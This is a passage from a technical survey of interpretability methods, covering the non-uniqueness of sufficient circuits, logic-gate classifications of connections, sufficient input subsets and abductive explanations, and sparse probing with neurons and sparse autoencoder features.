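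A preference for simplicity cannot break this tie, because swapping $A$ and $B$ leaves the network unchanged. Any rule that doesn't depend on the nodes' names must therefore rate $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ equally.

Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if unlimited evidence would be compatible with only one value. The keep-only test does not identify a circuit here because several pathways are each enough to produce the output, which is therefore *overdetermined*. *Underspecification* is a different problem, in which many predictive models fit the same data equally well, as when dozens of classifiers all fit one small set of labelled activations. Restricting the kinds of explanation allowed helps with underspecification, while overdetermination calls for more varied experiments on the network.

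One such experiment sets a single node to a chosen value and compares the model's output with the circuit's. If the node is outside the circuit, the circuit's output doesn't change.

| Intervention | Full model | $\{A\}$ | $\{B\}$ | $\{A,B\}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | $X$ | $X$ | $X$ | $X$ |
| set $A$ to 1 | 1 | 1 | $X$ | 1 |
| set $A$ to 0 | $X$ | 0 | $X$ | $X$ |
| set $B$ to 1 | 1 | $X$ | 1 | 1 |
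| set $B$ to 0 | $X$ | $X$ | 0 | $X$ |

Only $\{A,B\}$ matches the model in every row, so the smallest circuit that passes now has two nodes instead of one. Requiring a match in the rows that set a node to 0 amounts to the completeness criterion of Wang and colleagues.

Adding interventions can rule out circuits that previously matched perfectly but can't add any, because a circuit that passes a longer list of tests also passes a shorter one. In this example, though, we knew where to intervene. In a large network, a backup pathway may be active on only some inputs, and finding the interventions that expose it is an open problem.

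### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) classifies connections by how they combine at the node that receives them. In an AND gate, the receiving node has an effect only if all its incoming connections are intact. In an OR gate, one intact connection is enough. In an ADDER gate, each connection contributes its own amount.

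AND, OR and ADDER gates can all occur in a one-layer transformer with two attention heads. Suppose each head outputs 1 when intact and 0 when ablated, and let $x$ be the sum of their outputs. Then $\max(0, x-1)$ is an AND gate and $1 - \max(0, 1-x)$ is an OR gate. For the ADDER gate, Chen and colleagues have the second head output 1.5 when intact and use the sum itself, which is 0, 1, 1.5 or 2.5 depending on which heads are intact.

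The keep-only test and the removal test require different parts of these gates:

| Gate | Fewest connections that sustain its effect alone | Fewest connections whose removal destroys its effect |
|---|---|---|
| AND | all | any one |
| OR | any one | all |
| ADDER | all | all |

A search for the smallest sufficient circuit keeps only one connection of every OR gate, and a search for the smallest necessary circuit keeps only one connection of every AND gate. In both cases, the choice of connection is arbitrary.

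Most search methods look for sufficient circuits, so they lose parts of OR gates. Greedy deletion removes the first OR connection it tries, because the second still works, and then has to keep the second. Which one survives depends on the order of the search. Methods that learn a mask over all connections also keep only one, and which one depends on the mask's starting values. Other methods use gradients to estimate the effect of each connection while all the others are intact. These miss both connections, because neither has much effect while the other works.

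Chen and colleagues combine two searches. *Noising* ablates connections using activations from an altered prompt, and finds a set that sustains the behaviour. *Denoising* runs the model on the altered prompt and restores activations from the original one, and finds a set that prevents the behaviour from returning as long as the set's activations stay altered. They label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. To get a single circuit with all three kinds, they add each connection's scores from the two searches or average its two masks.

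The labels are only approximate. If one search returns many more connections than the other, some ADDER connections are mislabeled, so Chen and colleagues make the two circuits equal in size. Even then, by the logic above, greedy and mask-based denoising searches find one connection of each AND gate. Noising finds that connection too, so it is wrongly labeled ADDER.

The labels nevertheless matched behaviour in GPT-2 small. Removing two AND connections from the same receiving node did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one OR connection did little damage, and removing two ADDER connections did much more damage than removing one.

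Chen and colleagues then compared combined circuits with noising circuits on three tasks: completing a sentence with the right name, continuing a range of years, and grammatical agreement. The circuits had between 100 and 5,000 connections. At equal size, removing the combined circuits damaged the model more. When only the circuit was kept, the two kinds performed about equally well, except with the gradient-based method, where the combined circuits did much better. Chen and colleagues concede that because the circuits are similarly faithful, it is hard to show that theirs are superior, and they describe their contribution as largely theoretical.

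Their stability data are stronger evidence. They ran each search with 30 random seeds and counted the connections on which pairs of circuits differed. On the name task, with 5,000 connections per circuit, noising circuits differed from one another by more connections than combined circuits did. The gap was 127 connections with greedy search, 510 with learned masks and 15 with gradients. We would expect this pattern if much of the instability came from arbitrary choices within OR gates, because the gradient method keeps no OR connections and so involves no such choices.

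In GPT-2 small, OR gates almost always joined components to which Wang and colleagues had assigned the same role, whereas AND gates typically joined components with different roles. The number of gates of each kind is less clear, because the proportions depend on the search method as well as the model. Greedy search found AND, OR and ADDER connections in nearly equal numbers, while the other two methods found far fewer OR connections.

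Chen and colleagues also claim that any circuit can be represented as a combination of these gates, which seems too strong. If every term in an ADDER is positive, no combination of the three gates can make the output fall when a part is added. But adding a part does lower the output in both the XOR network described earlier and GPT-2 small.

### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated how common ties are by training networks so small that they could test every circuit. One network that learned to compute XOR had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They ran each of its circuits on its own, with all other neurons and connections deleted, and counted it as perfect if it got every validation example right. They found 85 perfect circuits. This count includes circuits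 that contain smaller perfect ones, such as the full network, so the number of minimal circuits is lower.

They then asked what each circuit computes. An interpretation assigns a logic gate to every neuron, with one range of activations standing for 0 and another for 1. Each neuron's interpretation must be consistent with those of the neurons that feed into it. The perfect circuits had an average of 535.8 such interpretations each, and 45,543 in total.

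Méloux and colleagues also worked in the reverse direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that carry its intermediate values. They tested each match with *interchange interventions*, in which they copied some neurons' activations from a run on one input into a run on another, made the corresponding swap in the algorithm, and checked that the outputs agreed. They tried two algorithms for XOR. Both matched the network perfectly, with a total of 159 different ways to place them on its neurons. In the OR example, setting $A$ to 1 is an interchange intervention, since $A$ takes that value on the input $X = 1$. Such interventions were enough to single out one circuit in that example, but not one algorithm for XOR.

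Méloux and colleagues trained networks on two-input logic gates and increased the hidden-layer width from two to five neurons. The number of explanations grew quickly with network size.

| Kind of explanation | Median at width 2 | Median at width 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretations of perfect circuits | 38 | 910,000 |
| Perfect placements of algorithms | 8 | 3,700 |

The medians exclude networks with no valid explanation. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit figures are underestimates because the experiment only tried circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

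Training a network of width three on more gates at once reduced the number of explanations per gate, probably because a network with more to compute has less room for duplicates. The number fell as the gates increased from one to four and did not change significantly after that.

According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the enumeration study also found many incompatible explanations for random networks, which have learned nothing, and Sutter and colleagues have proved that existing methods for matching algorithms to networks can, in general, do the same. The paper therefore recommends running the same search on copies of the network with random weights. With 20 copies, a trained network that was no different from them would outscore them all only about one time in 21.

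A single counterexample, however small, refutes the claim that passing these tests guarantees a unique explanation. But the counts may not hold for large language models. They rise with width and fall with the number of tasks, and language models have far more of both. The toy tests are also easy to pass, because there are only four distinct inputs (apart from added noise) and the circuit only has to output the correct 0 or 1. A test that compares probabilities for thousands of possible next words, over many prompts, would probably eliminate more candidates.

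Méloux and colleagues tested one larger network, trained to distinguish images of the digits 0 and 1. It had 784 inputs and two layers of 128 neurons, followed by three layers of three neurons and an output. They searched only the small final part and found 3,209 valid circuits. Each can be attached to the intact first part, so the whole network has at least that many. But the part they searched was tiny, so this is weak evidence about larger networks. They accept that large language models may behave differently, and argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

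### Choosing one explanation or judging by use

We could add criteria until only one explanation is left. Requiring sparsity still left more than one in the experiments of Méloux and colleagues, who also doubt that one extra node is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation. They see more promise in *causal abstraction*, a theory that requires an explanation to account for all of the network's states and give a causal justification for leaving out any component. In the OR network, this would rule out $\{A\}$, because $B$ matters when $A$ fails. They also suggest testing explanations against several complementary criteria instead of optimising a single one.

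Adding criteria makes the most sense if a network implements one particular algorithm. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that someone who believes a network does this still needs evidence that singles out that algorithm, though the paper doesn't dispute the belief itself.

Alternatively, we could judge explanations by what they let us do. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different entities but make the same predictions. In interpretability, Makelov and colleagues objected that some interventions work by activating normally dormant pathways, so the explanation misrepresents the model. Wu and colleagues replied, in part, that the explanation was still useful for predicting and manipulating the model's behaviour.

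On this view, an explanation needs a stated purpose. In the OR network, $\{A\}$ is a good explanation for someone who wants to predict the output on ordinary inputs. It would mislead someone who wants to switch the behaviour off, because disabling $A$ changes nothing. A measure of usefulness also needs a comparison with random networks, or it can give a high score to an explanation when there is nothing to explain.

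A third option is to report every explanation that fits. For the OR network, this means saying that either node is enough.

### Recovering the whole family

*Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (Tsui, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tries to find all the subset-minimal sufficient sets, which it calls *minimal witnesses*. In one example, a server goes down if its power supply fails or if both of its mirrored disks fail. The power supply is the smallest explanation of an outage, but a maintainer who knows only about that will not be prepared for a double disk failure. A search that rewards small sets tends to find only the power supply. Rewarding variety doesn't solve the problem, because it doesn't show when the list is complete.

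Their method trains a small neural network to propose sets in batches, and a verifier accepts or rejects each one. If sufficiency is monotone, accepting a set $S$ shows that every set containing $S$ is sufficient too. Each accepted proposal $S_i$ earns credit for the sets that no other accepted proposal in the batch covers:

$$\text{credit}_i = \mu\Big(\uparrow S_i \setminus \bigcup_{j \neq i} \uparrow S_j\Big)$$

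Here $\uparrow S$ is the collection of all sets that contain $S$, and $\mu$ of a collection is the probability that a random set belongs to it if we include each part in the set independently with probability 0.7.

Suppose a batch for the OR network contains $\{A\}$, $\{B\}$ and $\{A,B\}$. The proposal $\{A\}$ is the only one that covers the set with $A$ and without $B$, so its credit is $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$. By symmetry, $\{B\}$ also gets 0.21. The proposal $\{A,B\}$ gets 0, because the other two already cover everything it covers. Training therefore favours both minimal sets over the redundant one. If two proposals in a batch are identical, both get 0, which pushes the network towards sets it has not yet proposed.

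Tsui and colleagues first tested this on logical formulas with 14 variables, where all the minimal sets can be listed. Each formula had 18.1 minimal sets on average. Their method found 12.1 of them, and 76% of its successful proposals were minimal. Methods that reward each proposal separately found at most 4.3, even with the best size penalty setting.

They then searched for circuits in Qwen3-1.7B, a language model, which they divided into 448 attention heads and 28 MLP blocks. The tasks were ten subjects from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. They replaced the activations of components outside the circuit with activations from another question in the same subject. To pass, a circuit needed a recovery score of at least 0.8, calculated from KL divergence (how far one probability distribution is from another) instead of the logit difference.

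The search found 8.9 circuits per subject on average, all of them locally minimal. The circuits for a subject had little in common, as the families for three of the subjects show:

| Subject | Circuits found | Median size | Components in at least one circuit | Components in every circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14 | 55 | 189 | 7 |
| Second | 10 | 67 | 230 | 15 |
| Third | 8 | 49 | 136 | 10 |

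Someone who found only one typical circuit for the first subject would have listed 55 components, 48 of which were missing from at least one other circuit that also passed.

Some of this variety may come from using only 12 questions per subject in the search, rather than from redundancy in the model. On 24 new questions, the circuits' recovery scores averaged 0.38. Many of the circuits were therefore partly fitted to the original 12. Greedy deletion, which returns one circuit per subject, did about as well on the new questions, scoring 0.42.

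Sufficiency in Qwen3-1.7B is also far from monotone. When Tsui and colleagues added random components to circuits that the verifier had accepted, it rejected 83% of the enlarged circuits in Qwen3-1.7B and 56% in Qwen3-8B. The credit formula therefore treats many insufficient sets as sufficient, and the locally minimal circuits need not be subset-minimal. There is no complete list of minimal circuits for either model, so the share that the search found is unknown.

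## Keeping only part of the input

Before researchers searched networks for sufficient circuits, they searched inputs for small sets of features that fix the model's prediction. These features are words, pixels or entries in a table, and the network itself stays intact. Tsui and colleagues treat the two searches as instances of one problem.

As with ablated components, the features left out have to be replaced with something. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) sort the methods by the type of replacement in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*. Some methods use one fixed value, some draw values at random, and some require the prediction to stay the same for every value in a given range.

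### Working backwards from the full input

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, use fixed values. Let $f(x)$ be the model's confidence in its decision on the input $x$, and let $x_S$ be a copy that keeps the features in $S$ and replaces each of the others with its average over the data. A *sufficient input subset* is a minimal set $S$ for which $f(x_S) \geq \tau$, where $\tau$ is a chosen threshold. The search has three steps:

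1. Try masking each remaining feature, and permanently mask the one whose loss lowers $f$ least. Repeat until every feature is masked.
2. Restore features in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until $f$ reaches $\tau$. The restored features are the first subset.
3. Mask that subset and search the remaining features for another, until what is left can no longer reach $\tau$.

The first step continues even after $f$ has fallen below $\tau$, because $f$ may rise again later. Greedy deletion of circuit parts cannot get past such dips. The resulting subsets are locally minimal but not necessarily the smallest, and masking all of them together always undoes the decision. Finding the first subset takes $p(p+1)/2$ runs of the model for $p$ features, which is 20,100 runs for a 200-word review and over a billion for a 50,000-pixel image.

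In 422 networks that predict where proteins bind to DNA, the input subsets matched known binding patterns more closely than other methods' selections did. They also showed a difference between two digit classifiers with similar accuracy. The convolutional network relied on short connected strokes, while the perceptron relied on pixels spread across the whole digit.

### "Usually" and "always"

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, use random replacements. An *anchor* is a rule $A$ that holds for the input $x$ and satisfies

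$$\Pr_{z \sim D(\cdot \mid A)}\,[f(z) = f(x)] \geq \tau$$

where $f$ is now the predicted class and $D(\cdot \mid A)$ generates altered copies of $x$ that still obey the rule. Ribeiro and colleagues set $\tau$, the required precision, to 0.95. In "This movie is not bad", the words "not" and "bad" anchor a prediction of positive sentiment. The search starts from an empty rule and adds the condition with the highest estimated precision, until the rule passes with high statistical confidence. If several rules pass, the one that applies to the most inputs is preferable.

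*A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) gives a stricter definition. It defines a prime-implicant explanation as a minimal set of features that, once fixed, guarantees the same decision whatever values the other features take. Ignatiev and colleagues applied the idea to small neural networks in 2019, and it is now also commonly called an *abductive explanation*.

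Suppose a lender's classifier approves anyone who has a steady income and also has savings or a guarantor:

$$f = \text{income} \land (\text{savings} \lor \text{guarantor})$$

An applicant has all three. Among applicants in general, each of the three holds 80% of the time, independently of the others.

| Facts kept | Others set to "no" | Others drawn at random | Others take every value |
|---|---|---|---|
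| income | rejected | approved 96% of the time | can fail |
| savings, guarantor | rejected | approved 80% of the time | can fail |
| income, savings | approved | always approved | never fails |

Income alone is an anchor at the 0.95 threshold, because only 4% of applicants lack both savings and a guarantor ($0.2 \times 0.2$). It is not an abductive explanation, because the classifier would reject those 4%. The abductive explanations are income with savings and income with a guarantor. Whether a set of features is an anchor depends on the data as well as the classifier. If only half of applicants had savings and only half had a guarantor, income's precision would drop to 75% and it would no longer be an anchor, even with the same classifier.

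The "usually" test isn't monotone either. For an applicant with income and savings but no guarantor, keeping only income gives 96%. Also keeping the fact that there is no guarantor lowers this to 80%, so adding a true fact can make an anchor fail the test. The "always" test is monotone, because fixing another feature only removes cases to check. One pass of greedy deletion therefore ends at a subset-minimal explanation, by the same argument as for circuits. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) describes this procedure, with a verifier checking each deletion.

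One input can have several abductive explanations (*Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, 2026), and they can differ in size. Shih and colleagues list every decision of a small university-admissions classifier with four yes-or-no features: work experience, first application, entrance exam passed, and good grades. For a student with all four, work experience and good grades are enough to guarantee admission. If greedy deletion tries removing work experience first, it ends with the other three features instead.

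### What a guarantee costs

For linear classifiers, finding a smallest abductive explanation takes little more time than sorting the features, according to *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (2020). The problem is much harder for neural networks. Bassan and colleagues prove that finding the smallest sufficient subset is NP-complete if the features outside the subset are set to fixed values, and $\Sigma_2^p$-complete if the prediction must hold for every value of those features in a region around the input.

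Even approximating the smallest subset is hard. With fixed or random replacements and $n$ features, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a subset within a factor of $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ of the smallest, for any $\varepsilon > 0$, unless P = NP. Returning the whole input already comes within a factor of $n$. The percentage result of Adolfi and colleagues did not rule out an efficient algorithm that always finds a circuit at most twice the smallest size. This theorem rules out such an algorithm for input subsets, but both results cover only the worst case.

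Verifying even a single subset is NP-complete, so recent work tries to make the checks faster. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) merges neurons that behave alike into a smaller network, which outputs a range guaranteed to contain the original network's output. Any subset that fixes the smaller network's prediction also fixes the original's. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) use quickly computed bounds to discard irrelevant features without choosing an order in which to consider them. They report smaller explanations and shorter runtimes than VeriX+, an earlier formal method, on medium-sized to large networks. They also measure how far an explanation could be from a minimal one.

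For images, such guarantees usually cover only small changes to each omitted pixel's value, so the omitted pixels still carry most of their information. The certified circuits in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* have the same weakness.

### Subsets that make no sense to people

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, tested whether a sufficient subset contains the words a person would use. Their method, *input reduction*, repeatedly deletes one of the least important words as long as the prediction stays the same. They shortened questions about a paragraph (SQuAD), questions about an image (VQA), and the second sentence in pairs where the model judges whether the first implies the second (SNLI). Crowd workers then tried the same tasks with the shortened text.

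| Task | Average words left | Human accuracy, original | Human accuracy, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.3 | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| VQA | 2.3 | 76.1 | 40.6 |
| SNLI, pairs with an implication | 1.5 (all pairs) | 76.4 | 27.7 |

The SQuAD scores measure word overlap with the right answer. In one case, cutting the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did" left the model's correct answer unchanged and raised its confidence from 0.78 to 0.91. But the model still had the full paragraph, which may have contained one phrase that suited almost any question. The experiment therefore shows that the model needed little of the *question*, but not that it could answer from one word alone.

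Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, since nothing in ordinary training teaches a model to make uncertain predictions on fragments. When they fine-tuned the models to give uncertain predictions on reduced inputs, accuracy on full inputs barely changed. The average reduced SQuAD question grew to 5.0 words, and human performance on these questions rose to 51.6. The average reduced VQA question grew to only 2.9 words.

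Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found something similar in image classifiers. They ranked pixels by backward selection and kept the top 5% of each CIFAR-10 image, about 51 of 1,024 pixels. The networks classified these reduced images about as accurately as full images, and with slightly higher confidence on average. Four people who tried to classify 100 of the reduced images got 19.2% right, compared with 10% expected from guessing. On ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, a standard network needed an average of 9.1% of an image to be at least 90% confident. The pixels often lay outside the object. For a pizza, they traced the plate and the table. Carter and colleagues call this *overinterpretation*.

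### Are the cut-down inputs a fair test?

A few dozen pixels on a blank background don't resemble anything in the training data, so the network's response to them may reveal little about how it handles photographs. Searching for a subset makes this worse because it tries many unnatural inputs and keeps one that happens to produce high confidence. Some evidence supports this worry. One network classified its own 5% pixel subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second network with the same design was only 25.8% accurate on them.

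Carter and colleagues responded by reducing every training image to its selected pixels and training new networks only on these reduced images. They then tested the networks on unseen images reduced the same way, so the test inputs were of a kind the networks had been trained on.

| Network | Full images | Selected 5%, no retraining | Selected 5%, retrained | Random 5%, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
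| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 92.6% | 53.7% |

Retraining also worked when one architecture selected the pixels and another learned from them. Carter and colleagues conclude that the subsets contain real statistical patterns of the dataset. That seems right, but the positions of the 51 pixels, and not only their colours, may reveal the class, because the selection procedure used the whole image and the first network's prediction. Retraining shows that the selected pixels contain enough information to predict the class, but not that the original network relied on them when it had the full image.

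Another reply is to fill the gaps realistically. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues replace omitted words with similar words of the same part of speech, which keeps the sentences coherent. For images, they paste the kept regions onto another picture, and they admit that the results are bizarre. But realistic substitutes, like counterfactual activations, can reintroduce information the experimenter meant to remove. In the lending example, income alone became an anchor because the random replacements usually supplied the missing savings or guarantor.

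Bassan and colleagues instead change the model. Their network has two outputs, a prediction and a score for every input feature, and the features that score at least 0.5 form the subset. During training, the network runs a second time with the other features replaced, and training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda L_{\text{faith}} + \xi L_{\text{card}}$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions, the second penalises a changed prediction on the second run, and the third penalises large subsets. The weights $\lambda$ and $\xi$ set the balance between the terms.

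| Task | Replacement for omitted features | Input kept | Predictions preserved | Change in accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | worst shift found, up to 0.12 per pixel | 1.4% | 99.3% | +0.15 |
| MNIST digits | random values | 0.65% | 99.1% | +0.36 |
| MNIST digits | zeros | 23.7% | 96.5% | −1.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | worst shift found, up to 0.12 per pixel | 13.0% | 90.4% | −1.96 |
| ImageNet | worst shift found, up to 0.12 per pixel | 0.46% | 80.9% | −4.7 |
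| IMDB film reviews | mask token | 29.0% | 98.1% | −0.89 |
| IMDB film reviews | random words | 49.7% | 95.7% | −0.87 |
| SNLI | mask token | 39.0% | 95.9% | −0.32 |
| SNLI | random words | 53.7% | 95.4% | −0.61 |

The gain is clearest on SNLI. When Bassan and colleagues replaced omitted words with mask tokens, subsets from backward selection preserved only 49% of an ordinary model's predictions, and subsets from anchors preserved 40%. Those subsets were much smaller, at 10% to 13% of the words. The quality is closer on ImageNet, where backward selection preserved 77% of predictions with 0.15% of the pixels. But it took over four minutes per image, whereas the trained network produces its subset along with its prediction.

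In the MNIST rows, the subset's size depends heavily on what happens to the rest of the image. Eleven pixels are enough if the others may change only slightly, but about 186 are needed if the others are blanked out. The random-value row is harder to explain because it uses only about five pixels, surrounded by noise. Here too, the pixels' positions may reveal the answer, because the same network selects them from the full image and learns to recover its prediction from them. The method also trains a new model, so it can't explain one already in use.

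Even an exact and complete list of sufficient subsets would leave the computation open. The lender's rule could equally be written as

$$f = (\text{income} \land \text{savings}) \lor (\text{income} \land \text{guarantor})$$

This version gives the same decision for every applicant, so it has the same sufficient subsets under all three definitions. But the first version combines savings and guarantor before it checks income, while the second has two parallel routes to approval, and an applicant with all three facts would still get the loan if either route were removed. Telling the two versions apart requires measurements inside the network. Carter and colleagues accepted this limit when they introduced sufficient input subsets, which they meant to show what information a model uses without summarising the operations it performs.

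## Predicting from a few internal features

The least invasive way to measure what happens inside a network is to record its activations without changing them. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes these activations as input and predicts some property of the text, such as whether it is in French. According to Barez and colleagues, research with probes flourished between 2016 and 2019 and catalogued much of the information present in activations. An ordinary probe reads a whole layer, while a *sparse probe* is limited to $k$ units. These units can be neurons or the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

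Building a sparse probe takes four steps:

1. Run the model on texts with and without the property, and record the activations.
2. Choose $k$ units. The cheapest way is to compare each unit's average activation on the two groups of texts and take the $k$ units with the largest differences.
3. Fit a classifier on those $k$ units alone, usually logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of activations into a probability.
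4. Score the classifier on new texts, then repeat for other values of $k$.

Plotting the score against $k$ gives a curve much like the recovery curve for circuits. A high score at $k = 1$ means a single unit is enough to predict the property. A low score is as hard to interpret as it is for circuits, because finding the best $k$ units is NP-hard and the selection method may have missed them.

Testing on new texts is essential because, with so many units to choose from, the search can find some that fit the original texts by chance. Suppose a layer has 2,048 neurons, each equally likely to be on or off for any text, and we have five French texts and five English ones. Each neuron has a 1 in 512 chance of separating them perfectly (on for all the French texts and off for all the English ones, or the reverse), so we should expect about four neurons to do so by chance.

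### Neurons in the Pythia models

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used sparse probes on the MLP neurons of seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The probes tested for over 100 properties, including the language of a text, parts of speech, compound words and the occupations of people mentioned. When $k$, the number of neurons a probe could use, was small, they chose the neurons with a solver that can prove its choice optimal. For larger $k$, they repeatedly fitted a probe and dropped the neurons with the smallest weights, from 256 neurons down to 1.

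In the early layers, many single neurons almost perfectly distinguished a compound such as "social security" from phrases containing only one of its words. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons also fired on many unrelated phrases. Adding up the activations of three such neurons separated the compound from these phrases too, because "social security" activates all three and other phrases rarely do. The smallest adequate $k$ was therefore 1 or 3, depending on which other phrases the probe had to distinguish from the compound.

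In the middle layers, some single neurons were active almost only in one context, such as French text or code in the programming language Go. A neuron's score again depends on the choice of examples. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95 (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of titles detected, and 1 is perfect). But less than half of its activations were on titles. The rest were on section headings, which were too rare in the comparison texts to affect the score.

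Larger models concentrated properties in fewer neurons on average, but this varied by property. Programming languages and facts about people became more concentrated with scale, while parts of speech and compound words hardly changed. Some of the simplest properties of text were most concentrated in the smallest models. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a larger model has room for neurons dedicated to rarer properties, but can also split a broad property into finer ones. For example, it might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting instead of one neuron for all words in capitals. A probe for capitals would then need more neurons, even though the model represents capitals in more detail.

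Some properties were not concentrated in a few neurons. Sparse probes were poor at telling true factual statements from false ones, and their accuracy kept improving until they used about 1,024 neurons, when it reached 90% in the best layer. Even then, Gurnee and colleagues think the probe was detecting the model's response to unexpected completions rather than falsehood itself.

They also checked whether neurons are a meaningful unit. For compound words, the best single neurons predicted better than the best of a set of random directions in the same activation space. The concentration therefore depends partly on using neurons as the coordinate system.

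### Sparse autoencoder features against ordinary probes

Since many neurons each respond to several unrelated things, the directions learned by an SAE might be better units. If each direction matched a single concept, a probe could use only the few relevant ones and would need less data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 binary classification datasets, mainly with Google's language model Gemma-2-9B.

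Their SAE probes used 16 or 128 features, chosen by difference in average activation. They compared these probes with five standard methods that use the model's ordinary activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network. They mainly tested whether adding SAE probes to these five methods improves results when the best method is chosen by its score on validation data (examples set aside for that choice). Validation scores are a poor guide when labels are wrong or the test data shifts, so in those cases they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

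| Condition | What varied | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ample, balanced data | nothing (up to 1,024 training examples) | slightly worse with SAE probes added |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | no gain from SAE probes |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples positive | no gain from SAE probes |
| Label noise | up to 50% of training labels flipped | logistic regression better on average |
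| Distribution shift | test texts translated or otherwise altered, 8 datasets | logistic regression better |

The outcomes with ample data, scarce data, imbalance and label noise were much the same in a second model, Llama-3.1-8B.

The standard methods could use the whole activation vector, so losing to them does not mean that the information was spread out. Some single SAE features did very well on their own. Kantamneni and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.999, another identified places in Italy with 0.989, and a third recognised basketball players with 0.943. Using more features usually helped, though, and for most datasets the AUC rose smoothly with $k$.

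A high score from one feature can also come from a shortcut in the dataset. On three datasets for classifying news articles by topic, the same feature had an AUC of about 0.99, apparently because it responded to text length. Another feature, which fired mainly on punctuation, distinguished human writing from ChatGPT's with an AUC of 0.82. The ChatGPT texts in that dataset ended in a full stop more often than the human ones.

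A feature that matches a property may match only a narrow version of it. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the "living room" sentences into French, the AUC of that feature fell from 0.999 to 0.64. The feature had captured the English phrase rather than the concept of a living room, so it didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

SAE probes did have an advantage on CoLA, a set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Many of the labels are doubtful, and in a sample, the majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of them. Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on the original labels and scored them against the vote. Overall, the probes were about equally accurate. But on sentences where the vote differed from the label, a single SAE feature did best, followed by the 128-feature probe, with logistic regression well behind. The single feature must therefore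 have done worse on the remaining sentences. It may have done best where the vote and label differed because a classifier with one input is too simple to learn the labellers' mistakes.

These results conflict with two more favourable reports. Bricken and colleagues found in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on a single dataset about bioweapons. They used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues mostly used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried whole-prompt SAE probes on 60 datasets, SAE probes' share of wins rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes also used the whole prompt. Gallifant and colleagues (2025) also reported wins on safety-related datasets, but again against ordinary probes that used one token. Their probes used every SAE feature, so the result isn't evidence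 for small feature sets.

Better SAEs might change the outcome. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs released between 2023 and 2024 and found a slight but not statistically significant improvement over time. They also note that even a dictionary of the model's true concepts might give probes only a mild advantage.

### Information that is present but not used

A probe shows that information about a property is present in the activations, but not that the model computed the property or uses it later. Researchers have three main controls to distinguish these possibilities.

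One check is to train the same probe on random labels, with each word in the vocabulary assigned an arbitrary label. If the probe learns these labels as well as the real ones, it may be memorising words. Sparse probes are less prone to this because a classifier with few weights can't memorise much.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends another control, which is to compare the trained model with copies that have random weights. The paper applied it to probes that predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative from the activations of BERT, an early transformer. Probes on the trained model did much better than guessing at every layer. Probes on 100 random-weight copies also beat guessing, and the trained model's results were not statistically distinguishable from theirs at any layer. A random network still assigns each word its own vector, so the average vector for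 a review reflects which words it contains, and a probe can learn which of those words are favourable.

The results from the random copies show that comparing trained BERT with guessing credits it with information already in the input, not that it lacks information about sentiment. The relevant measure is how much the trained model adds to that information. For parts of speech, only trained BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the random copies.

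The paper also tested a Pythia model on the coordinates of places. The token vectors that enter its first layer explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. With random weights in all later layers, this figure fell to about 38% by the last layer, whereas with the trained weights it rose slightly. Training had therefore added some spatial structure in these layers, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest. All these probes read whole layers, but the same control applies to sparse probes if the search for the best units is repeated in every copy with random weights.

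The most direct control is to remove the information and see whether the model's behaviour changes, an approach called amnesic probing. When Gurnee and colleagues set a French neuron to zero in the smallest Pythia model, its average prediction loss on French text rose by 8%, and other text was almost unaffected. In the largest model, zeroing one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. Zeroing neurons that predicted people's gender or occupation, or whether they were alive, hardly affected the model's own answers to questions about these attributes.

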